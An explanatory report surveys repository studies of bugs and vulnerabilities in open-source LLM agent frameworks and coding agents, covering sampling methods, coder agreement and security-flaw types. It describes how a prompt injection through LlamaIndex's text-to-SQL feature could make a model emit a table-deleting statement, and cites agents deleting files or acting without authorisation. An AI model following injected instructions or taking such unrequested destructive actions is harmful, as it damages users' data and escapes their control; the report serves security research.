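# Safety and security bugs in open-source LLM agent frameworks: what repository studies show

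## How are bugs in LLM agent software collected and counted?

An LLM agent is a program in which the output of a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, determines what a computer does next. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out the actions. Programmers often build that software on an agent framework, a library or runtime that lets a language model plan, keep state and call tools. Five widely used frameworks, LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, are open source, so anyone can read their code, their users' bug reports and the fixes that followed. Much of the evidence on bugs in agent software comes from repository mining, in which researchers systematically examine these public records to learn what goes wrong when language models act through tools. The results depend heavily on which records a team includes.

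### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove the old log files from a project. The framework sends the model this request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool (here, one that deletes files) and its arguments (the file paths). Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The framework reads the tool call, runs the matching code to delete the files, and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model may then output another tool call, and the loop continues until it replies without one.

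A bug can occur at any of these steps. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) divides a framework into five layers. The Intelligence layer formats prompts for the model and parses its replies. Action holds the tools and the components that execute code, and Knowledge holds memory and stored data. Orchestration controls which agent works next and when the work stops, while Infrastructure keeps the framework running and writes the logs. In the log-file example, a faulty parser in the Intelligence layer could garble a path, or a tool in the Action layer could accept a path outside the project.

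The deletion tool may be part of the agent's own code or of a separate program called an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard from November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the custom connectors that developers had been writing for every data source. The protocol's architecture page names three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user works with, and it creates one client for each server. The server offers the tools and can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. In the example, the host would first request the server's list of tools, and after the model's reply the client would send the server a request with the tool's name and arguments.

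The host keeps the full conversation and handles permissions, while the server receives only what it needs for the call. A server asked to delete a file therefore gets the path but not the conversation that would show whether the user wanted the file deleted. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and control access, but it only recommends that a human be able to deny a tool call. These checks matter because the protocol is widely used. In the notes for its July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

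### What makes a bug safety-relevant

A safety-relevant bug is either a security vulnerability or an operational safety failure. A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's rules should forbid. An operational safety failure is harm an agent causes in ordinary use, without an attacker, such as deleting files nobody asked it to touch. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining operational safety by "unintended harm that arises during benign, goal-directed use" and separating it from malicious exploitation.

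One defect can be both a security vulnerability and a cause of operational failure. For example, a deletion tool that accepts any path on the disk is a vulnerability if an outsider can influence the path, but it also leads to an operational failure if the model gets the path wrong. The distinction still matters for counting because the two kinds of harm leave different records.

### Issues, advisories and scores

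The most common record is the issue, a public post in a project's tracker where someone reports a problem or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed code change, which maintainers review and then accept or reject. When a pull request refers to an issue, a researcher can match the reported problem to its fix.

Vulnerabilities are also reported in advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability, its severity, and its affected and fixed versions. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) takes its data from the advisories on GitHub, the site that hosts most of the projects discussed here. Advisories often include a CVE identifier, which is unique to each vulnerability, and a CWE number, which gives the type of weakness from a standard list. For example, CWE-770 covers software that allocates resources without a limit.

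The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let numbering authorities, which include software makers, open-source projects and vulnerability researchers, decide what counts as one vulnerability. Under these rules, two conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should count once. For separate flaws, an authority should ask whether maintainers could fix each one independently. Insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, but an authority may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. If an agent framework runs model-written code by default, whether that counts as a vulnerability may therefore depend on how clearly the manual says so.

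CVSS severity scores run from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The page also states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and that NVD staff assume the worst when a notice lacks details. A vulnerability published with no details therefore gets a 10.0, which can inflate average scores.

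In April 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, began adding severity scores only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, as MeriTalk reported. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also stopped routinely adding its own score where the numbering authority has given one. NIST (2026) put its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". A study that compares severity before and after that spring will therefore be comparing scores from different sources, with some scores missing.

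Operational safety failures mostly fall outside the CVE system. Under CVE rules, authorities should not count behaviour without a security impact, and when an agent misreads an instruction, there is no attacker to exploit the mistake. Researchers have to look for these cases in issue trackers, which have no official severity scores, so Al Hasan and Biswas had to create their own five-point scale, modelled on CVSS.

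### Framework bugs, application bugs and task failures

Issue trackers mix very different complaints, which Zhang and colleagues sort into three levels. A framework-level bug is a defect in the framework's own source code that occurs regardless of the model's abilities. An application-level bug occurs when a developer building on the framework misuses its functions or gets their own logic wrong. A task-level failure occurs when the code works as intended but the agent still misses its objective, for instance because the model made something up.

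The user sees the same missing files whether the cause is a framework bug, an application bug or a task failure. It is a framework bug if the framework garbled a path that the model wrote correctly, an application bug if the developer pointed the deletion tool at the wrong folder, and a task failure if all the code worked but the model picked the wrong files.

Zhang and colleagues studied only framework bugs. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied applications in *When Agents Fail*. They went through 4,341 posts and code snippets, annotated 1,268 of them, and excluded GitHub repositories maintained by the framework makers, so the two studies' GitHub data come from different places by design. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because those frameworks' trackers held mostly interface bugs, local setup errors and similar problems. They kept 13 repositories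 of models and coding tools, including Claude Code, to capture failures of the underlying models.

If an agent wipes a database because of an error in the model's reasoning, the framework study excludes the incident as a task-level failure, however serious the damage. A low count of such incidents among framework bugs would therefore not show how often they happen.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish faults, which are static defects in code or configuration, from failures, which are incorrect behaviour that someone can observe from outside. In one SmolAgents case, the failure was that a manager agent could not hand work to its team members. The fault was in a built-in prompt, which named the argument for delegating work "request" instead of "task". Users report failures, but the fault often becomes clear only in the repair, so studying both requires issues with a fix attached. This requirement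 shaped how the team collected its data.

### From 820 issues to 409

The team began with closed issues that carried a bug label, newest first, in the official repositories of the five frameworks. They kept those that GitHub listed as "completed", which excluded issues closed as "not planned". Then they searched each issue's timeline for a linked pull request. Because GitHub limits automated queries, they read only the first 100 events per issue and capped the number of linked issues at 500 per framework. By the cutoff date, 11 August 2025, they had 820 candidates.

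| Framework | Candidates | After sampling | After manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 419 | 100 | 88 |
| LangGraph | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 96 | 96 | 77 |
| AutoGen | 183 | 183 | 146 |
| SmolAgents | 97 | 97 | 81 |
| Total | 820 | 501 | 409 |

The restriction to closed issues with a confirmed fix probably affects the result the most. It removes false alarms and reports that nobody could reproduce, and it gives the researchers a code change from which to read the cause. But it also removes every bug that maintainers could not fix, had not fixed yet or did not regard as theirs to fix. To see whether bugs recur across frameworks, the researchers later filed 11 reports themselves. One led to a fix, six drew reproductions or fixes from the community, and in the other four the maintainers either called the behaviour a design boundary or offered an alternative solution. The researchers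 regard these 11 as genuine faults, but several might never have passed their own filter.

Public bug issues are likely to miss a larger share of safety bugs than of ordinary bugs. The CVE Program notes that disclosure policies commonly include an embargo, a period in which a vulnerability stays secret while the supplier prepares a fix. A flaw that a researcher reports privately may therefore never appear as a public bug issue. People also report only the bugs they notice, and a permission check that silently fails to run is harder to notice than a crash and may go unseen for months. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures. Such a sample also can't show how long repairs take in general, because a bug that is still open has no repair date.

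The technical limits have smaller effects. Relying on bug labels favours projects that label their issues diligently. Searching for a linked pull request misses fixes that a maintainer made without linking them to the issue. The limit of 100 events can miss a fix that came at the end of a very long discussion, and such discussions probably include the contentious cases. The limit of 500 seems to have had no effect, since even LangChain had only 419 candidates.

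The researchers cut the 820 candidate issues to 501 by randomly sampling 100 of LangChain's 419, so that one framework would not dominate. LangChain's share falls from 51% of the candidates to 22% of the final set, while AutoGen's rises from 22% to 36%. To make the pooled percentages describe the original candidates, one would have to count each sampled LangChain issue about four times. The researchers say they wanted a taxonomy, not an estimate of prevalence. Their finding that just over half of the 409 bugs showed up as crashes or errors therefore describes this particular mix of frameworks.

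Manual checks then removed 92 more, including duplicates, issues without a fix, reports that described several bugs at once, and fixes that touched only test code or peripheral tools such as CrewAI's command-line program and AutoGen Studio. Without duplicates, the count measures distinct bugs, not how many people ran into them. Removing multi-bug reports may exclude some of the messier incidents, and the count omits vulnerabilities in peripheral tools, even widely used ones. The remaining 409 bugs are not all in framework code. They include 51 documentation faults and 11 cases of user misuse, which the study's own definitions seem to place at the application level. Excluding those 62 leaves 347 bugs.

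Other teams filter issues differently, which can change the main figure they report. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers bugs that a model's behaviour triggers in the software around it. It starts with 32,373 issues from four projects. Keyword filters reduce these to 18,161 bugs, then to 11,288 whose reproduction involves a call to the model, and a filter by engagement leaves 3,037. Of these, 255 are bugs of the kind being studied. That is 8.4% of the 3,037 and 0.8% of the original 32,373, but the second figure means little because the researchers did not label the issues they had filtered out.

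Al Hasan and Biswas did not require issues to have been fixed, so they could include unresolved cases that Zhang and colleagues exclude. They had three language models screen 16,586 issues. The models flagged 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of these as safety failures, so about 31% were false alarms. These figures don't show how many real incidents the models wrongly discarded.

### Reading and labelling the bugs

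After collecting the issues, researchers read and categorise them. Most of these studies use open coding, which means building the categories while reading the material instead of starting from a fixed list. In the framework study, one author first read all the issues and fixes to draft the categories. Two authors then independently labelled each bug's symptom, root cause, affected component and triggering conditions. They worked in 11 batches, two with 5% of the data each and nine with 10% each. After each batch they compared labels, discussed disagreements and refined the categories, and a third author stepped in when they could not agree. The manual analysis took six person-months.

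To measure how well two coders agree, researchers use Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and very often if one category is much more common than the rest. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

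In an invented example, two coders sort 100 issues into "safety-relevant" and "other". Both choose "safety-relevant" for the same 15 issues and "other" for the same 75. They disagree on the remaining 10, with each coder choosing "safety-relevant" for five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder used "safety-relevant" for 20 issues and "other" for 80, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. It is lower than observed agreement because most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

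Zhang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.68 in the first round, 0.96 in the second and above 0.89 in every round from the third on. The jump between the first two rounds deserves little weight because each covered only about 20 to 25 issues. The high values in later rounds are more informative. They show that two people who had discussed every earlier disagreement applied the categories in the same way. It is less certain that a third person with only the written definitions would do so, and kappa does not measure whether the categories were the right ones.

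Coders seem to find it harder to agree on a bug's root cause than on its effect. Islam and colleagues had two coders label GitHub issues after long practice on Stack Overflow posts. The coders agreed completely on each bug's effect and reached a kappa of 0.94 on its type, but only 0.71 on its root cause.

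## What share of reported bugs concerns safety or security?

Few of the bugs that users report in agent software are security bugs. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). It labelled 66 of these (1.7%) as security bugs and 67.0% as functional bugs, in which a feature fails or does the wrong thing. The 1.7% probably understates the share of safety-relevant bugs, because the researchers' labels for causes and symptoms give figures about twice as high, and because people who find vulnerabilities often report them privately.

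### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

The researchers started with 6,051 issues that had a bug label and that maintainers had closed by 12 December 2025. They removed duplicates, test posts, reports about obsolete versions and complaints caused by user error. Two authors made these decisions independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. Three authors built the categories by sorting 200 issues from each tool, then labelled the rest, adding categories where an issue did not fit. Each bug received one type, one root cause, one symptom and one location in the software.

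| Tool | All issues | Classified bugs | Functional bugs | Security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 2,343 | 1,567 (66.9%) | 37 (1.6%) |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,192 | 795 (66.7%) | 22 (1.8%) |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 329 | 225 (68.4%) | 7 (2.1%) |
| Total | 26,675 | 3,864 | 2,587 (67.0%) | 66 (1.7%) |

The remaining bugs concern usability and the interface (17.9%), compatibility (7.6%) and performance (5.9%). The differences between the tools' security shares mean little, because Gemini CLI, which has the highest share, would have had the lowest with three fewer security bugs.

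The security label covers vulnerabilities and also "unintended destructive actions", such as a destructive operation on a repository without proper confirmation, so some operational safety failures are probably among the 66. The count excludes others, because the researchers do not treat a model's occasional wrong answer as a bug and may classify a tool's consistent misreading of an instruction as a functional bug. If an agent misunderstood a request and deleted the wrong files, the failure could therefore count as a functional bug or not count as a bug.

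Counting by root cause or symptom gives higher totals than the 66 bugs whose type is security. By root cause, 160 bugs (4.1%) fall under permissions and security. By symptom, 128 (3.3%) fall under security and data management, so at least 62 of these must have some other type. Both totals include many ordinary failures. In 133 of the 160 cases, an operation failed because it lacked privileges or the platform blocked it. Of the 128, 46 were problems with the system's credential store. The other 82 include 41 bugs in which the tool acted silently or without authorisation, 33 in which it could reach files it should not have, and eight credential leaks. These 82 bugs are 2.1% of the total, which is perhaps the best single estimate from these data.

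The tools also rank differently depending on which label is used, and neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing among them. Claude Code has the lowest security share by type but the highest by symptom, at 4.6%, compared with 1.5% for Gemini CLI and 1.3% for Codex.

The three repositories are not all fully open source, although Zhang, Uddin and colleagues describe them that way. The Codex command-line tool is open source, according to OpenAI's *Open source*, but the editor extension and the web version are not, and bug reports for all of them go to the same tracker. Google released Gemini CLI as open source in 2025. Claude Code is proprietary, and Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars companies that offer it in their own products from modifying it. Its GitHub repository has no open-source licence, and about 512,000 lines of its code became public in March 2026 only because Anthropic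 accidentally shipped a file, according to *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, a guide from the software company Fast.io. Claude Code accounts for 61% of the classified bugs. The researchers had no published source code to check for these bugs, so they based the root causes on what users and developers wrote in the issues.

### Bugs in the frameworks

Zhang, Zhang and Tan sorted 409 framework bugs into categories, none of which is about security, so their study doesn't show what share of the bugs concerns security. It does show where frameworks tend to break.

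Crashes and errors were the main symptom (54%), followed by failures to start (11%) and unexpected output (10%). Just over half of the bugs (52%) came from general programming mistakes, most often a case that the code did not handle. Another 22% had causes specific to agents:

- a mismatch between the framework and a model or its interface (12%)
- faulty handling of the information an agent works from, such as prompts and conversation history (6%)
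- faulty coordination of agents and steps (4%)

The rest were problems with dependencies or the environment (11%), documentation faults and user misuse.

The Intelligence layer, which connects the framework to the model, had the most bugs, 101 of 409 (25%). In one AutoGen case, a Gemini model responded only to the last of several system messages, and the developers fixed this by merging the messages into one. Fewer than half of the fixes in this layer came with a test. Orchestration had 20% of the bugs, and Action, the layer with the tools, had 15%.

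That 25% is an average, and the share varies widely between frameworks. The layer accounts for 36% of the bugs in LangChain and LangGraph, which the researchers treat as one framework, 29% in AutoGen, 19% in SmolAgents and 8% in CrewAI. In the three coding agents, 6% of the bugs were in the part that communicates with the model and plans, 38% in the part that handles tool calls and 25% in command execution. The two studies define their layers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the gap may exist because a framework has to work with many companies' models, while a coding agent works mainly with its own maker's.

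Zhang, Zhang and Tan nevertheless conclude that the frameworks have much in common. For each pair of frameworks, they compare the share of bugs that falls into each category. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two frameworks' shares in category $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

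and the similarity is $1 - \sqrt{JSD}$. Two identical distributions score 1, and two with no category in common score 0. The frameworks scored 0.80 to 0.88 on root causes, 0.76 to 0.86 on symptoms and 0.62 to 0.81 on components.

These scores make the frameworks seem more similar than they are. Suppose there are only two categories of bugs. If one framework has 60% of its bugs in the first category and 40% in the second, and another has the reverse, their similarity is 0.83. If the split is 72% to 28%, again reversed, their similarity is still 0.62. Two frameworks can therefore score at the low end of the range even when most of their bugs are in different categories.

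The measure also compares only proportions, so it can't show whether the same bugs recur across frameworks. To test that, the researchers took 35 bugs, looked for counterparts in the other frameworks, and found at least one for 16 of them (46%). They picked some of the 35 because those bugs involved features the frameworks share, so the figure for all bugs is probably lower.

### Safety problems under other names

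Fourteen of the 409 framework bugs (3.4%) have the symptom "User Configuration Ignored", meaning the framework silently ignores a setting. In a LangChain example, a user asked for four GPUs and the computation ran on the CPU instead. That bug is a nuisance, but if the ignored setting forbids the agent to delete files, the same kind of defect removes a safeguard without the user having reason to suspect it. This can happen when a parameter never reaches the function that needs it, a fault that rarely produces an error message.

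Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code includes two safety or security bugs among the ordinary "Fixed" entries for version 2.1.251, in the same list as a fix for a slow display. In one, search tools in some cases did not apply users' rules against reading certain files. The other involved an administrator's setting that turns off auto mode, in which Claude Code asks for permission less often. If the setting arrived mid-session, a session already in auto mode stayed in it.

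Bugs with other labels can also involve safety problems. In one CrewAI case, a user who had chosen models from a company other than OpenAI got an authentication error because the planning feature silently called an OpenAI model. Zhang, Zhang and Tan class this as a documentation fault, since the manual did not mention that planning needed an OpenAI key. With a valid key, the call would presumably have worked and sent the user's data to a company they had not chosen.

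### Classifications without a security category

Several other teams have classified bugs in agent software without a security category. Islam and colleagues, who studied applications, sorted theirs into eleven types:

| Bug type | Stack Overflow (%) | GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| API or library | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| Configuration | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Argument | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Prompting | 6.3 | 5.6 |
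| Model | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Reference to a wrong or missing module | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Parsing of model output | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Resource limitation | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Initialization | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Availability of a model or service | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A missing permission check would probably count as a logic bug here, because that type includes the absence of proper guarding conditions. The effect labels don't identify safety or security bugs either. They include crashes, wrong output and silent failures, but none covers damage to a user's files or exposure of their data. The researchers could not determine the effect of 27% of the GitHub bugs.

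*A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) grouped the labels that maintainers had attached to 10,813 closed issues from eight projects, including LangChain, AutoGen and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. None of the groups is for security, and any security labels may be in "Other" (4%). An issue can have several labels, and the most common groups were the programming language or framework (31%), project workflow (24%) and triage (23%), which all help maintainers organise their work. Bugs (22%) came next, followed by infrastructure (14%), data processing (11%) and agent issues such as planning and tool use (10%).

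These percentages seem to be shares of all closed issues, about a fifth of which had no label. Among labelled issues, the bug share would be about 28%. Three quarters of the issues came from Semantic Kernel and Haystack, so the figures largely reflect how those two teams use labels.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied a broader sample of 385 faults from 40 repositories. They sorted the faults into 14 categories and the symptoms into 12, again with no category for security. The largest fault category was dependency and environment management, with 72 faults. They put credential and permission problems under "External Access", along with wrong addresses and broken connections.

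The researchers designed their categories to find out why agents fail to work, so none of these results means that the security share is zero.

### Why trackers hold so few security bugs

This is largely because companies ask people not to post vulnerabilities in public. By August 2025, Anthropic was directing vulnerability reports on Claude Code to HackerOne, a platform for private disclosure. OpenAI's *Security Policy* (2026) for Codex directs reports to Bugcrowd, a similar platform, but OpenAI added it to the repository only in February 2026, after the coding-agent study had ended.

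Some private reports later become public as advisories, which a study of issue trackers could miss entirely. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* covers 226 advisories that GitHub published in 13 months for 84 packages built around language models.

Researchers often search public records for security bugs by keyword, but this method is unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) searched LLM projects for words such as "security", "vulnerability", "attack" and "CVE" and found 914 merged pull requests, but reading them turned up only 100 real vulnerabilities. Keyword searches can also miss security fixes, which is harder to measure. For example, a fix for an ignored deny rule may contain none of those words.

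GitHub's advisory format has no field for whether a language model was involved, so the advisory study also had to rely on keywords. Of the 295 advisories found this way, 35 affected packages unrelated to language models.

Users also choose what to report. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues suggest that developers report failures that block their work and often tolerate or correct poor model output. A tool that slightly exceeds its permissions may not block anyone's work. Research teams that search for such cases find more of them. Al Hasan and Biswas searched specifically for operational safety failures and confirmed them in 3.3% of the issues they screened.

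### Shares, counts and rates

The 1.7% is the number of security bugs divided by the number of all classified bugs, so it also depends on how many other bugs there are. If a tool's developers fixed every display glitch before release, its security share would rise even though the tool would be no less secure.

The number of security bugs per project avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on how each team labels and closes its issues. Claude Code had 37 security bugs, Codex 22 and Gemini CLI seven, but the classified bugs are 31% of all Codex issues, 16% of Claude Code's and only 4% of Gemini CLI's. The advisory figures average 2.7 per package, excluding packages without an advisory.

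The most useful figure for someone deciding whether to run an agent would be a rate per unit of use, such as security failures per thousand sessions or per million tool calls. None of these studies measures such a rate, because issue trackers and advisories do not record how much people use the software. Without usage data, even a clear trend is hard to interpret. Islam and colleagues found that Stack Overflow posts about agent bugs peaked in 2023 and then declined, but they could not tell whether agents had become easier to build, fewer people were building them, or developers had started asking ChatGPT instead.

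## What kinds of security flaw occur in agent frameworks and applications?

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines 221 published vulnerabilities in 50 popular projects. Most are types that also affect ordinary web applications, such as missing permission checks. However, the most common single cause is passing a language model's output to a tool without adequate checks, which is specific to software built around these models. The researchers started from known vulnerabilities, which avoids having to find them in issue trackers, where they are rare.

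### The sample and the types of flaw

To choose projects, Shen and colleagues searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 results with the most stars (a rough measure of popularity), and added projects from two curated lists. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and software that was not an agent, then kept the 50 with the most stars from the remaining 123. The sample includes frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex as well as applications such as MetaGPT, which writes software.

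The vulnerabilities come from the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and GitHub issues. The researchers included issues because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. They searched the issues for "security" and "vulnerability" and removed irrelevant results by hand.

The study covers two kinds of attacker. One has an ordinary user account and sends hostile requests to an agent on someone else's server. The other controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, but never contacts the agent. The first kind matters less when people run an agent on their own computer and are its only users, so the totals describe shared services better than personal tools.

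| Type of flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Count | Mean CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Run their own program code | 48 | 9.24 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 39 | 8.15 |
| Faulty authentication or authorization | Act without logging in or beyond their permissions | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact addresses they choose | 20 | 7.41 |
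| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | Crash or overload the software | 16 | 6.52 |
| SQL injection | Change the commands sent to a database | 15 | 8.70 |
| Cross-site request forgery | Send requests in a logged-in user's name | 8 | 7.90 |
| Command injection | Run operating-system commands | 7 | 8.32 |
| Exposure of private information | Read sensitive data | 6 | 7.76 |
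| Four other types | Various | 7 | 3.10 to 6.77 |

Code injection is the most common type of vulnerability (22%) and has the highest average severity. Code, command and SQL injection together account for 70 of the 221 vulnerabilities (32%). Shen and colleagues attribute the code injection flaws to the fact that many agents have to run code to do their work. They attribute path traversal to the variety of files and other resources that agents handle, and the authorization flaws to developers who put features before access control. These explanations are plausible, but the study has no comparison group of other software, so it can't show that agents have more of these flaws than similar programs without a model.

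The mean CVSS score is 7.89 and the median 7.95, and 74% of the vulnerabilities rate as high or critical. These figures cover flaws that someone found and thought worth publishing, which are probably more severe than the average flaw.

### Where the flaws are

Shen and colleagues also recorded each flaw's cause and the part of the software it was in. One of these parts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

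| Component | Flaws | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 (43%) | Missing permission checks (34), unchecked file paths and other resource paths (33), other conventional web flaws (28) |
| Tools | 68 (31%) | Unchecked model output (52), unchecked user input (15), an encryption key written into the code (1) |
| Presentation of results | 29 (13%) | Scripts that run in the browser, without the model's involvement (25) or written by the model (3), and misleading information (1) |
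| RAG | 12 (5%) | Untrusted documents (9), faulty processing or retrieval (3) |
| Parser of model output | 7 (3%) | Faulty handling of particular outputs (7) |
| Prompt management | 5 (2%) | Unsafe user input in prompts (3), untrusted prompt files (2) |
| Model | 3 (1%) | Untrusted model settings (2), an unhandled error during output (1) |
| Outside the application | 2 (1%) | Causes in other software (2) |

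Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs seem to be concentrated in different parts of the software. In the study of 409 framework bugs, the layer that formats prompts and parses replies had the most bugs, a quarter of the total. Of the 221 vulnerabilities here, only 15 (7%) were in the prompt, model and parser components. The comparison is rough because the two studies divide the software differently and cover different projects. The difference is still plausible, because a badly parsed reply usually just stops the agent from working, and becomes a security problem mainly when the result reaches a component that can do damage, such as a tool.

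Shen and colleagues call a vulnerability agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves prompt management, the model or RAG. They count 82 of these, 37.1% of the sample. The total matches the sum of the 27 flaws in the RAG, parser, prompt and model components, the 52 tool flaws caused by unchecked model output, and the three scripts written by the model.

This definition includes some flaws in which the model makes no mistake or isn't involved. One of the study's examples is a LangChain component that reads a website's list of its pages and loads those pages into an agent's document store. An attacker who controlled that list could make the component load confidential pages from an internal network or run forever. The fault is in the page-fetching code, and any program that collects web pages could have it.

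The model's output triggers 63 of the flaws, or 28.5% of the sample: 52 in tools, seven in parsers, three in the presentation of results and one unhandled error. This smaller figure is probably the better measure of how often the language model itself makes a difference.

### From a question to a database command

Shen and colleagues classify 52 flaws as LLM2Tool vulnerabilities, in which model output reaches a sensitive tool without adequate checks. These make up 76.5% of the flaws in tools and are the most common root cause in the study.

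The researchers' main example is a feature of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data. The feature lets people query a database in ordinary language, without knowing the database language SQL. It works as follows:

1. A user asks a question, such as how much each product has sold.
2. LlamaIndex inserts the question into a prompt template, along with a description of the database's tables and the variety of SQL it uses. The user controls only the question.
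3. The model replies with an SQL statement that should answer the question.
4. A parser extracts the statement from the reply.
5. LlamaIndex runs the statement on the database and returns the result.

For an ordinary question, the statement only reads data, but LlamaIndex did not check this between the fourth and fifth steps. A user could enter an instruction to the model instead of a question, a technique known as prompt injection. The model might then produce a statement that deleted a table, and LlamaIndex would run it. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-23751*, the flaw affected five of the framework's query components in versions up to 0.9.34.

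This attack starts with a person's text, passes through the model, and does its damage in the database. Nobody has to break into the model or alter it.

By contrast, another LlamaIndex vulnerability was a conventional SQL injection. A component that searches stored documents inserted the user's search text directly into an SQL statement that a programmer had written. An attacker could use the search text to change the statement and ultimately take control of the computer. The standard fix is to send the statement and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

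That repair doesn't work for the text-to-SQL feature because the model, rather than the programmer, writes the whole statement. The model works from text that mixes the developer's instructions with the user's question. Developers can check the finished statement or limit the database account's permissions, but either measure may also block legitimate requests.

Other tools can have the same flaw with different consequences. The result is code injection if the tool runs program code, command injection if it runs terminal commands, and possibly server-side request forgery if it fetches web addresses. Shen and colleagues' tables list flaw types and root causes separately, so they don't show how many of the 48 code injection flaws involved a model.

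Some maintainers do not accept that these are vulnerabilities in their software. In response to the report, a LlamaIndex developer said that text-to-SQL features will always be exploitable and that developers who build on the framework have to use them safely. The developer added that the project's security policy generally excluded SQL vulnerabilities from bug bounties and CVE identifiers. This argument has some merit, because the tool is meant to run model-written SQL, and how much harm it can do depends on the permissions that the developer building the application gives it. But the argument holds only if those developers know about the risk, and many users of the finished application will not. The number of recorded model-to-tool flaws would also be lower if every project took this position.

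### Evidence from other samples

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in a much broader range of software. The 77 projects include tools for training models, running them and logging their use, as well as chat interfaces and agent frameworks. The paper classifies 431 of the vulnerabilities (81.5%) as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models.

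The largest groups of traditional security flaws are path traversal (121), injection (91) and access control (76), similar to the most common types in Shen and colleagues' sample. The two studies are not independent, though, because both cover LangChain and LlamaIndex and use the CVE database.

The 18.5% and the agent study's 37.1% measure different things. Of the 98 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues consider specific to language models, 54 concern the handling of files and other resources. In 28 of these, software loads a model file unsafely and can run code hidden inside it before the model has produced any output. Another 16 are conventional weaknesses in systems for managing language models, which the researchers include because of what is at stake. In one of them, a user from one organisation could edit or delete another organisation's prompts.

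Only 24 of the 529 (4.5%) involve unchecked model output. Eleven of these led to code or command injection, five to SQL injection, four to file manipulation, three to cross-site scripting and one to server-side request forgery. The share in the agent study is several times higher, mainly because much of the software in the broader sample, such as training libraries, has no tools for a model to call.

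Agent frameworks account for 41 of the 529 vulnerabilities, an average of 3.4 for each of the 12 projects. Applications and front ends average 10 per project. Frameworks are not necessarily safer, because two thirds of the sample came from huntr, a platform where people choose which projects to examine and are paid for the flaws they find.

Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 publicly accessible internet services and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Ollama (which runs models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a platform for building applications) accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. The survey probably understates the role of frameworks, because a library such as LangChain runs inside other programs and is hard to recognise from outside.

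*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* covers more recent evidence, 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The most frequent labels were code injection (24), unsafe deserialization (22), command injection (22), operating-system command injection (19), cross-site scripting (19) and path traversal (18). Unsafe deserialization can run an attacker's code while turning stored or transmitted data back into objects that a program can use. It accounts for only three of the 221 agent vulnerabilities. One likely reason for the difference is that the advisories also cover software for running models, such as vLLM.

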